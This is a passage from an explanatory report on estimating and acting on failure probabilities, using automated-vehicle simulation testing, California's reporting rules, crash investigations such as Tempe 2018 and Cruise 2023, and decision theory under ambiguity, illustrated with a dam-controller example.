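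For the same reason, finding no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the search is known to be thorough. Finding hundreds may also mean little if they all require a combination of events that happens once in a century. Deciding whether to act therefore requires estimating how likely each failure is.

To bound the probability of failure, Dietrich and colleagues first search for the conditions in which a system tends to fail, then use importance sampling to concentrate their runs there. They tested this on a car that brakes to avoid the vehicle ahead. A simplified model that assumed hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, had classed certain starting positions as safe, but some of them led to a crash when the car braked at only 3 metres per second squared. With 100 times as many runs, the gap between the upper bound on the crash probability and the true value shrank by a factor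 of about 100, compared with about 10 for ordinary sampling. The researchers knew the true value because the "true" system in this test was also a simulation.

### False confidence and false alarms

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in its real counterpart. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this gap can mislead. If the simulator is gentler than reality, the system passes tests that it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence and leaves real dangers in place. If the simulator is harsher than reality, or has faults of its own, it produces false alarms, which are failures that would not happen on the road. Developers may then spend months on a problem that does not exist, or make a car so cautious that it brakes for no reason.

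The researchers reviewed 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the gap for automated driving. Nearly all of them, 222, reported some kind of check, but few followed the gap all the way from its causes to its consequences:

| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
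| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies reported measurements from at least two of these families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. This matters because a difference in one family does not reliably predict a difference in another. A more realistic camera image may have no effect on how the car drives, while a tiny delay may determine whether it stops in time. To find out which differences matter, researchers would have to trace them from the sensors to the car's behaviour and then to the test result. Even the 61 studies may not do that, since a study can report two measurements without connecting them.

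The review covers only peer-reviewed work, so car companies may have better unpublished evidence. Of the 235 studies, 188 released no code, data or other material, which makes their results hard for outsiders to check.

### One small car, four kinds of test

For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the drives in a simulated copy. They also tried two intermediate methods. In one, the real car moved around the room but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

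They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other used lidar, which measures distances with light, to locate obstacles before planning a path around them. On an easy course, both systems succeeded every time in every kind of test. The table shows how often they failed on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room:

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real test |
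|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm, and the next two show false confidence. The camera system produced both kinds of error, so the developers could not have corrected the simulator by making all its results more pessimistic or more optimistic.

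The simulator got the car's movements wrong too. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. The error in right turns was only 0.16 metres. Driving the real car with simulated sensor data removed these errors, but the camera system still failed all five runs on the harder course. Perception seems to have been the main problem. When the researchers gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

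These are very small samples. If the true failure rates were equal, a split as uneven as the first row's would happen less than 1% of the time, but splits like those in the second and third rows would happen about 8% and 10% of the time. The exact match between mixed reality and the real test in the second row is also weak evidence, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The failures did tend to happen in the same places, which is better evidence that they had the same causes. Mixed reality looks promising, but these tests used a model car in a laboratory, and the results may not hold for a full-size car in a storm.

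### Correcting a simulator with paired tests

If developers run the same test in the simulator and in reality, they can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. In the cut-in example, engineers might stage 100 cut-ins on a test track using a soft dummy car, and simulate the same 100:

| | Crash on the track | No crash on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the simulator | 2 | 0 |
| No crash in the simulator | 18 | 80 |

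The simulator's crash share is 0.02, which is 0.18 too low on average. Adding 0.18 gives 0.20, so the corrected estimate is 20 crashes per 10 million trips, which is the true rate.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this idea to robots using prediction-powered inference. This technique makes a first estimate from many simulations, then uses a small number of paired tests to correct its bias and produce a valid confidence interval.

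Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more flexible version. With n paired tests and k additional simulations, their estimate is

average of (F − βG) over the pairs + β × average of G over the additional simulations,

where F is the real result and G the simulated one. The number β controls how far to rely on the simulator. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

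(1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × the variance from the real tests alone,

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If ρ is close to 1, cheap simulations can replace most of the real tests. If it is close to 0, they add nothing, but the best β is then close to 0 as well, so they do no harm.

Luo and colleagues found that the correlation between simulated and real results can be very high or very low. For a car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, it was 0.995. With 138 paired tests and 781 additional simulations, they got an estimate as precise as one from 807 real tests. For a four-legged robot's ability to keep to a given speed, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation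 to about 0.6, but the variance was still only 6% lower than with real tests alone, partly because they had used some of the pairs to train the model.

The correlation between simulated and real results for the staged cut-ins is 0.29, closer to the robot's than to the intersections'. At that correlation, even unlimited simulations would reduce the variance by only 8%. The corrected estimate has a 95% interval of about 12 to 28 crashes per 10 million trips, almost the same as the interval from the track tests alone. Pairing removes the simulator's bias, but it can make the estimate much more precise only if the simulator predicts well which tests will end in a crash.

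### Too few pairs in an emergency

Real emergencies are rare, so developers have few real results to pair with simulated ones. If they paired 138 randomly chosen trips, the chance that even one included a dangerous cut-in would be about 0.14%. The simulator could match reality almost perfectly on those trips and still be wrong by a factor of ten in an emergency. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance, not tail risk. It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conditions the system will operate in, but developers often choose to test interesting or dangerous conditions.

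Staging emergencies provides more pairs, but still not many. Even if the simulator matched the track result in all 100 staged cut-ins, by the rule of three there could still be up to a 3% chance of a real crash that the simulator missed. That is more than the 2% chance of a crash it was supposed to estimate. Staging also works only for emergencies that somebody has thought of, and a driver who swerves in front of a test car on purpose may not move like one who does so by mistake.

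Developers can use the simulator to choose which real tests to run. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the results of earlier real tests to correct the simulator's predictions separately in each region of the possible scenarios. They then pick tests that seem likely to fail and differ from those already run. This found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives with the same number of real tests, though in two of the four tasks a second simulation took the place of real tests. Because the method favors tests that seem likely to fail, the share that fail does not estimate how often the system will fail in use.

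A pair of tests can also become outdated. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that retraining the driving system or replacing a sensor model can change which differences matter. Developers may then need new pairs.

After every storm at the dam, engineers can compare how fast the water rose for a given amount of rain with the simulated rise. They can also test the gates and gauges. But they cannot let the dam fail several times to measure how much water it can withstand. A simulator could run thousands of extreme storms and produce a failure probability of 0.005 with a very narrow interval. If the simulated wall were weaker than the real one, and the true probability were 0.0005, the controller would open the gates when it should have left them shut, despite the narrow interval.

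## What do the records of automated vehicles show about emergencies?

Automated cars have faced real emergencies on public roads for years. Since 2014, California has required companies that test them there to report some of these events. Investigators have also reconstructed a few crashes almost second by second, which makes it possible to compare what a car computed with what it did and what happened next.

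### Counting disengagements

Until April 2026, California mainly counted disengagements. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, gives the old definition. A disengagement happened when the autonomous mode switched off because the system had detected a failure, or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. In a car with no driver, it was any shutdown of the autonomous mode that was needed for safety.

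Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the last full year of reports, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Nearly half of those miles were driverless.

The reports left out simulation, driving on private roads or in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025, but it did not have to report disengagements from its commercial service. The reports therefore covered cars in development much better than the cars that most people rode in.

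Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, used the figures to argue that Nuro, which supplies driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, was not ready for the public. The numbers below come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
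| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Nuro's rate of disengagements almost certainly rose by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, since the counts are large enough to rule out luck as the explanation. The software may have got worse, or Nuro may have moved its tests to harder roads or told its drivers to take over sooner. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Taken at face value, the table would imply that Zoox's cars are three times as safe as Waymo's.

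### Why an inattentive test driver improves the figures

Suppose that a car makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles, and that three different people could be sitting behind the wheel:

| Test driver | Dangerous errors caught | Needless takeovers | Miles per disengagement | Dangerous errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Careful | 9 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Inattentive | 5 | 0 | 20,000 | 5 |

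The car is the same in every row, but it looks best with the driver who misses half of its dangerous errors.

Zhao and colleagues, whose conservative method for judging a car's safety appeared in an earlier section, argue against disengagement rates because of this dependence. A disengagement is passive when the car detects a problem and hands over control, and active when the driver steps in although the car has detected nothing. A driver may step in needlessly because a traffic pattern is unfamiliar or the ride is uncomfortable. If neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash, no disengagement happens.

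As an automated car improves and its driver rarely has to intervene, the driver watches less closely and is slower to believe that intervention is needed. Suppose that an update halves the car's dangerous errors from ten to five per 100,000 miles, and that the driver, who used to catch 90% of them, now catches 40%. Disengagements for dangerous errors fall from nine to two, which looks like an improvement, but the number of errors that nobody catches rises from one to three. A company can also lower its disengagement rate simply by telling its drivers to intervene less.

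Zhao and colleagues still consider the data useful, because many disengagements are near misses that can help engineers find and fix faults. In earlier work, the team fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found that the models could forecast later disengagements, especially after a correction based on their past errors. They recommend such forecasts for planning road tests but object to relying on them for safety claims, because even a model with a good record cannot detect that the latest update has made the car worse until failures occur.

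An assessor could still use the trend by treating the model's forecast as a prior belief and testing it against miles driven. The assessor would first have to remove needless takeovers from the log and add the dangers that nobody noticed. The model would also have to be calibrated at high levels of confidence, so that forecasts it made with 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked whether models meet this condition.

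When a person takes over from an automated car, no one can see what the car would have done, just as opening the dam's gates prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened had they stayed closed. A company can simulate what the car would have done, but the simulation may differ from reality. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains a draft of the new rules, proposed that companies report every unplanned disengagement, even if a simulation later suggested that it had been unnecessary. Simulation errors would then not have affected which disengagements the public heard about.

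### What California counts now

That draft kept the disengagement reports and made them monthly. The final rules, which took effect on 28 April 2026, dropped them and introduced several other counts. A braking event must meet all of these conditions:

- The car is in autonomous mode on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.
- It brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
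- Its speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour.

An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it in person or remotely. Companies must also report system failures, which are malfunctions that keep the system from driving reliably and lead a test driver to take over. Police officers who see an automated car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must pass on to the DMV.

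The counts differ in what they can reveal:

| Count | Vehicles covered | Possible sign of a false alarm | Possible sign of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking events | Test vehicles only | Hard braking for little or nothing | Hard braking that started late |
| Immobilizations | Driverless test and commercial vehicles | A needless stop | Rarely any |
| System failures | Mostly vehicles with a test driver | A malfunction that caused a needless handover | A danger that the driver caught |
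| Crash reports | All | A rear-end crash after needless braking | A crash after the car failed to act |
| Police notices | All | A car blocking traffic | Dangerous driving that an officer saw |

The braking reports are the most promising for false alarms. According to the California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template*, companies must state what kind of object triggered the braking, and "no recognized object" is one of the options. They must also give the distance to the object and the closing rate, which is how fast the car was approaching it. From these, anyone can calculate the braking needed to avoid it, as the square of the closing rate divided by twice the distance. Two invented entries show how this could work:

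| Object | Distance | Closing rate | Braking needed | Braking used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle | 10 m | 11 m/s | 6.1 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Object on the road | 40 m | 10 m/s | 1.3 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

In the first case the car needed nearly all the braking it used, and perhaps should have started sooner. In the second it used almost five times as much as it needed, which looks like an overreaction. However, the distance and the object type are the car's own measurements, so if it mistook a plastic bag for a rock, the entry would record a rock.

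The thresholds come from research on human drivers. The DMV cites a 2018 review in which definitions of hard braking clustered around half the acceleration of gravity, and a 2021 analysis in which a similar figure best identified problem drivers. When a person brakes hard, it often means they reacted late. An automated car may also brake hard because it has detected something that is not there, so a count of its hard braking combines late reactions with false alarms. A company could lower the count by improving the car or just by making it slower to brake.

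The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) required companies to start filing monthly reports on 26 August 2026 and to file their first quarterly reports by 30 September. No figures from these reports appear to be public as of early December. The figures will include miles driven, so rates can be calculated. They will not include the probabilities the cars computed, so they cannot show whether the forecasts were calibrated. They will also omit braking events from commercial fleets, which drive most of the miles.

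The new rules also require an ordinary car to drive 50,000 miles with a test driver before its maker can get a permit for driverless testing. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate was no higher than 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate of 3.77 that Waymo uses as its benchmark. The requirement may keep out companies that have hardly tested at all, but meeting it is not evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver.

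### A wrong probability or a misread situation

Investigations of single incidents provide details that counts leave out and can help identify what kind of error a system made. They cannot show how often a system fails, because investigators choose cases in which something went wrong.

Suppose the dam controller keeps the gates shut and the dam fails. The controller may have had the correct water level but underestimated the chance that a full reservoir would break the wall. More records of full reservoirs would help with that error. Alternatively, a blocked gauge may have led it to treat the reservoir as half full, and its probability might have been good for a reservoir at that level. That error calls for a better gauge, or for a controller that allows for the possibility of a blocked one.

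### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its reconstruction in 2019. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then kept changing its classification:

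| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other object | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane, missing the car |
| 1.5 | Other object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds.

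The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. By then, a crash was unavoidable. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow down, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

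For the first four seconds, the system wrongly predicted paths that did not lead to a collision, so a lower threshold for action would have helped little. In the last second, it correctly forecast a collision, but its rule was to wait before acting. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the system identified the emergency, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles per hour.

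The delay prevented some needless emergency stops, but it also postponed braking by a second in every real emergency. This might have been defensible with an alert operator, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, supervision tends to weaken when a car rarely needs it. Uber later removed the delay. When it ran the crash data through its updated software, the software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

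The crash also shows that counts of hard braking can look better when a car brakes too late. The car slowed by only about 4 miles per hour before the impact, too little to count as a braking event under California's new definition.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

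Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the system had wrongly identified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The system was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is usually sensible. The woman's legs were in a camera's view, but the system did not keep track of her after the impact.

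Some invented numbers show how this differs from an ordinary error of probability. Suppose that pulling over after a side impact injures someone 1 time in 1,000, but is certain to do so if a person is under the car. Suppose also that the action threshold for staying put is 0.005. If the system allows a 1% chance that someone is under the car, its harm forecast for pulling over is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

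and it stays where it is. If it does not allow for that possibility at all, its forecast is 0.001, and it pulls over.

In that sense, misreading a situation produces a wrong probability. But 0.001 is the right figure for side impacts, and data on thousands more would only confirm it. Lowering the threshold below 0.001 would have kept the car still, but it would also have left cars standing in traffic after every minor bump. The system needed a reason to consider that a person might be under the car.

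In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered about 5 million miles without a driver. A single event in that distance is compatible with any rate from about one per million miles to one per 200 million, so most of the evidence for Cruise's narrower range must have come from something other than those miles.

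The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service. The company had shown officials a video of the crash, and according to the Assembly's briefing, it faced claims that it had paused the video before the dragging. The permit decision was therefore partly about whether the regulator could trust the company's evidence. The same question applies to every count in the previous tables, because companies supply most of the data.

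### Stopping is an action too

Cruise's car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. The risk that remains depends on how and where the car stops, so it may not be minimal.

Sudden braking meant to prevent a collision can cause one. American regulators investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard without need, leading other drivers to run into them. They closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled its software. The Assembly's briefing attributes the braking to miscalculations. If that is right, the cars treated ordinary traffic as an emergency, and this is the clearest case of wrong probabilities among these incidents.

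The briefing also cites research finding that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This suggests that some of the cars braked for false alarms, but the percentage doesn't measure how many did, because some of the cars had good reason to brake and some of the drivers behind would have hit any car.

Switching off can also be dangerous. In October 2021, the software in a Pony.ai test car wrongly treated a harmless rounding discrepancy as a sign that the car was not where it should be. The automated system shut down in response, which was more dangerous than the discrepancy itself, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

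An automated car that stops gently can still block the road. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority described a series of emergency calls about automated cars that had stopped in traffic, some for minutes and some for hours. That August, Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews, and the company agreed to halve its fleet. The new immobilization reports therefore record how long the car was stopped and the speed limit. The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* also has codes for blocking an emergency vehicle, stopping on rail tracks and interfering with an emergency scene.

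These details are useful because the action threshold depends on how much harm stopping does. Suppose that hitting someone is a loss of 1,000. If stopping on a quiet street is a loss of 0.1, the car should stop whenever the chance of hitting someone exceeds 0.0001. If stopping in a freeway lane at night is a loss of 20, the threshold is 0.02, which is 200 times higher. A car that used the same threshold everywhere would stop too readily on the freeway or not readily enough on the street.

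### The San Francisco blackout

The harm done by stopping also depends on how many other cars are stopping. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

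The cars read the lights correctly, and there is no sign that they misjudged the danger of any particular crossing. Pausing to ask was probably reasonable for a single car, but the rule failed when hundreds of cars followed it together. Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and that 20 employees take a minute over each request. The employees can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which is more than enough. If a blackout triples the number of requests to 2,400, the queue grows by 1,200 every hour, and cars that would have paused for a minute soon block the road for much longer.

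This risk would not show up on ordinary days, because the requests then arrive independently. Waymo has since updated its cars to handle blackouts better.

The briefing gives the blackout as an example of the stops that immobilization reports should reveal, but it also mentions that the cars eventually completed their trips. Under the new definition, a car that waits for advice and then drives on by itself is not immobilized, however long it waits. If most of the cars recovered this way, a repeat of the blackout might produce few immobilizations.

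### From construction zones to the freeway ban

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Its most serious dispute with its regulator so far began later, with events that caused no publicly known injuries.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Waymo cars drive into active freeway construction zones, and the company soon suspends freeway trips |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars and reports more than a dozen such entries |
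| Late July | Freeway trips resume after a software update |
| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a passenger in one of the May incidents wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and swerved around trucks. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer on Interstate 280 had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

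The cars seem to have misread these situations. A car that recognised a closed construction zone should not have entered it, even if it calculated a low chance of harm. It seems more likely that the cars treated the closed lanes as open road and the police manoeuvre as slow traffic to overtake. Waymo's recall concerned the detection of construction zones, which fits this explanation. But no investigator has published what the cars computed, so this remains an inference.

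The company's good crash record is little help here because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Entries into closed lanes would also be easy to miss in the new statistics, because a car that drives smoothly in and out again has not crashed, braked hard or become immobilized. It would appear only if a test driver took over and the company classed the event as a system failure, or if a police officer issued a notice.

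What happened after the software update also supports Zhao and colleagues' warning about trends. Service resumed at the end of July, and the next incursion that the DMV cites came about 14 weeks later. If there were none in between, extrapolating from those weeks would have suggested that the fix had worked, but the DMV concluded in November that it had not. Its spokesperson said in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) that "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment posed an imminent hazard. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101.

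The DMV's rules define an imminent hazard as a condition that creates a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the regulator restricts operations before it finishes investigating. That is a harm forecast, although the rules give no number for it. If there were about 16 entries and none injured anyone, the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 17% on the chance of injury per entry. The record is therefore consistent with both a trivial risk and one that would be intolerable with people working in the road. Three cars that make the same mistake on the same night are hardly independent, so the true upper bound is higher.

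The DMV may have been right to act on such a forecast, since a single entry could kill several workers and Waymo could keep operating on other roads. But the ban also prevents anyone from seeing what driverless cars would have done on the freeways, so if no worker is injured this winter, that will not show whether the ban was necessary.

Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and it can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting evidence that it has fixed the problem. The rules do not specify how much evidence is enough. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed construction zones, Waymo would need about 3,000 correct responses in a row, all with the same software. If the specialist takes over before it is clear whether the car would enter the zone, the encounter counts as neither a correct response nor a clear failure.

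## How should one choose when the probability itself is in doubt?

When the DMV barred Waymo from the freeways, the chance that a construction-zone entry would injure someone could have been anything from almost zero to 17%. The dam controller can face similar doubt. Suppose the dam's engineers have two models of the wall and are 90% confident in the first. The chance of failure tonight is 0.0001 in the first model, well below the action threshold of 0.001, and 0.02 in the second, far above it.

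### The average probability

The standard answer in decision theory is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. For the dam this is the same as minimising expected loss, and the only probability that matters is the average:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00209.

This is more than twice the threshold, so the controller opens the gates, even though the engineers are 90% confident in a model under which the gates should stay shut. Leaving them shut has an expected loss of 0.1 if the first model is right, but 20 if the second is. Opening them ruins the farmland, which is a loss of 1 under either model.

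Almost all of the 0.00209 comes from the second model. If the engineers gave that model a weight of 4% instead of 10%, the average would be 0.0009 and the gates would stay shut. Few engineers could say whether their doubt about a model is closer to 4% or 10%.

The average is enough for tonight's decision, but not for working out how to respond to new evidence. Suppose the engineers chose their weights before the 40 quiet nights. Such a run has a 99.6% chance under the first model and a 45% chance under the second, so Bayes' rule cuts the second model's weight to 4.7% and the average to 0.00104. Three more quiet nights would bring the average below the threshold. Someone certain that the chance was exactly 0.00209 would not change their mind after any number of quiet nights. The possibility that new evidence will change the decision is one reason it can be worth waiting for information.

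### When the argument behind a forecast may be wrong

Both models could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The calculation for the Cruise car with a person underneath had the same form.

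For the dam, suppose there is only one model, with a failure chance of 0.0001, and a 1% chance that it has a serious flaw. The result depends on how likely the dam is to fail if the model is flawed:

| Chance of failure if the model is flawed | Overall chance of failure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0003 | Leave shut |
| 0.09 | 0.001 | Either |
| 0.2 | 0.0021 | Open |

There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies that found dose errors in 1–2% of drug administrations, and a check of papers in two leading journals that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results. But there is hardly any evidence about the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues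 call the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

Before an American particle collider started up, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The calculation had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have been around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. When the researchers corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe held up.

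A flaw could mean that the danger is larger or smaller than the report claims. When the reported probability is tiny, correcting for a possible flaw usually raises it, because almost any other value is higher. When the forecast is high, the correction can lower it. If the controller's 0.005 came from a model with a 30% chance of being flawed, and similar dams failed on 1 such night in 10,000, the corrected figure would be about 0.0035.

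Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since no argument can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils because nobody has a reason to fear one risk more than the other. At the dam, both options carry real dangers, so the engineers have to ask how their reasoning about each could be wrong. Independent arguments help because a disaster missed by one would also have to be missed by the others. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and testing the theory on smaller, more common accidents.

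### Reasons to look beyond the average

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. For the first patient, every test supports that figure. For the second, the tests contradict each other and two-thirds is the doctor's best guess. Under expected utility theory, the doctor must make the same recommendation for both, but Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

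Economists call doubt about probabilities ambiguity, and much of their work on it began with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In one version, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black. The other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. Each bet pays 10 if it wins:

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
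| Red or yellow | 2/3 |

Suppose an urn holds black, red and yellow balls, and people know only that one third are black. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance. But no single probability for red can justify both choices, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

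There is also a practical reason to care about more than the average. Luck evens out over many decisions, but an error in a shared model does not. If 1,000 similar dams relied on the same two models and all left their gates shut, there would be a 90% chance that the dams would almost certainly all survive and a 10% chance that about 20 would be lost. The expected-loss rule would still require opening every gate, but the owners might reasonably want to know that their losses would come all at once.

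### Preparing for the worst case

So far, opening the gates has only ruined farmland. Now suppose that the released water might also kill people downstream, which would be a loss of 1,000, the same as a dam failure. The engineers have a best guess and a range for each danger:

| Choice | Danger | Best guess | Range | Expected loss at best guess | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shut | Dam fails | 0.005 | 0 to 0.02 | 5 | 20 |
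| Open | Deaths downstream | 0.0005 | 0 to 0.03 | 1.5 | 31 |

On the best guesses, the controller should open the gates. The best-known alternative to expected utility is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived from conditions on a person's preferences. It replaces the single probability with a set C of possible ones and gives option f the value

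V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P[u(f)] is the expected utility of f if P is the right probability. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest value. In terms of losses, this means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss, so the controller keeps the gates shut, because 20 is less than 31.

The best guesses do not affect this decision. Even if the engineers lowered their best guess for deaths downstream from 0.0005 to 0.000005, the gates would stay shut as long as the range reached 0.03. The decision would change only if the top of that range fell below 0.019.

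Who sets the range therefore matters a great deal. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if someone's preferences meet their conditions, exactly one convex set C fits them. That result helps an economist describe a person's choices, but an engineer can't use it to decide which probabilities to include. A set inferred from choices may also reflect more than beliefs, since Nehring (2016) argues that nobody can infer what lies behind behaviour by formal reasoning alone.

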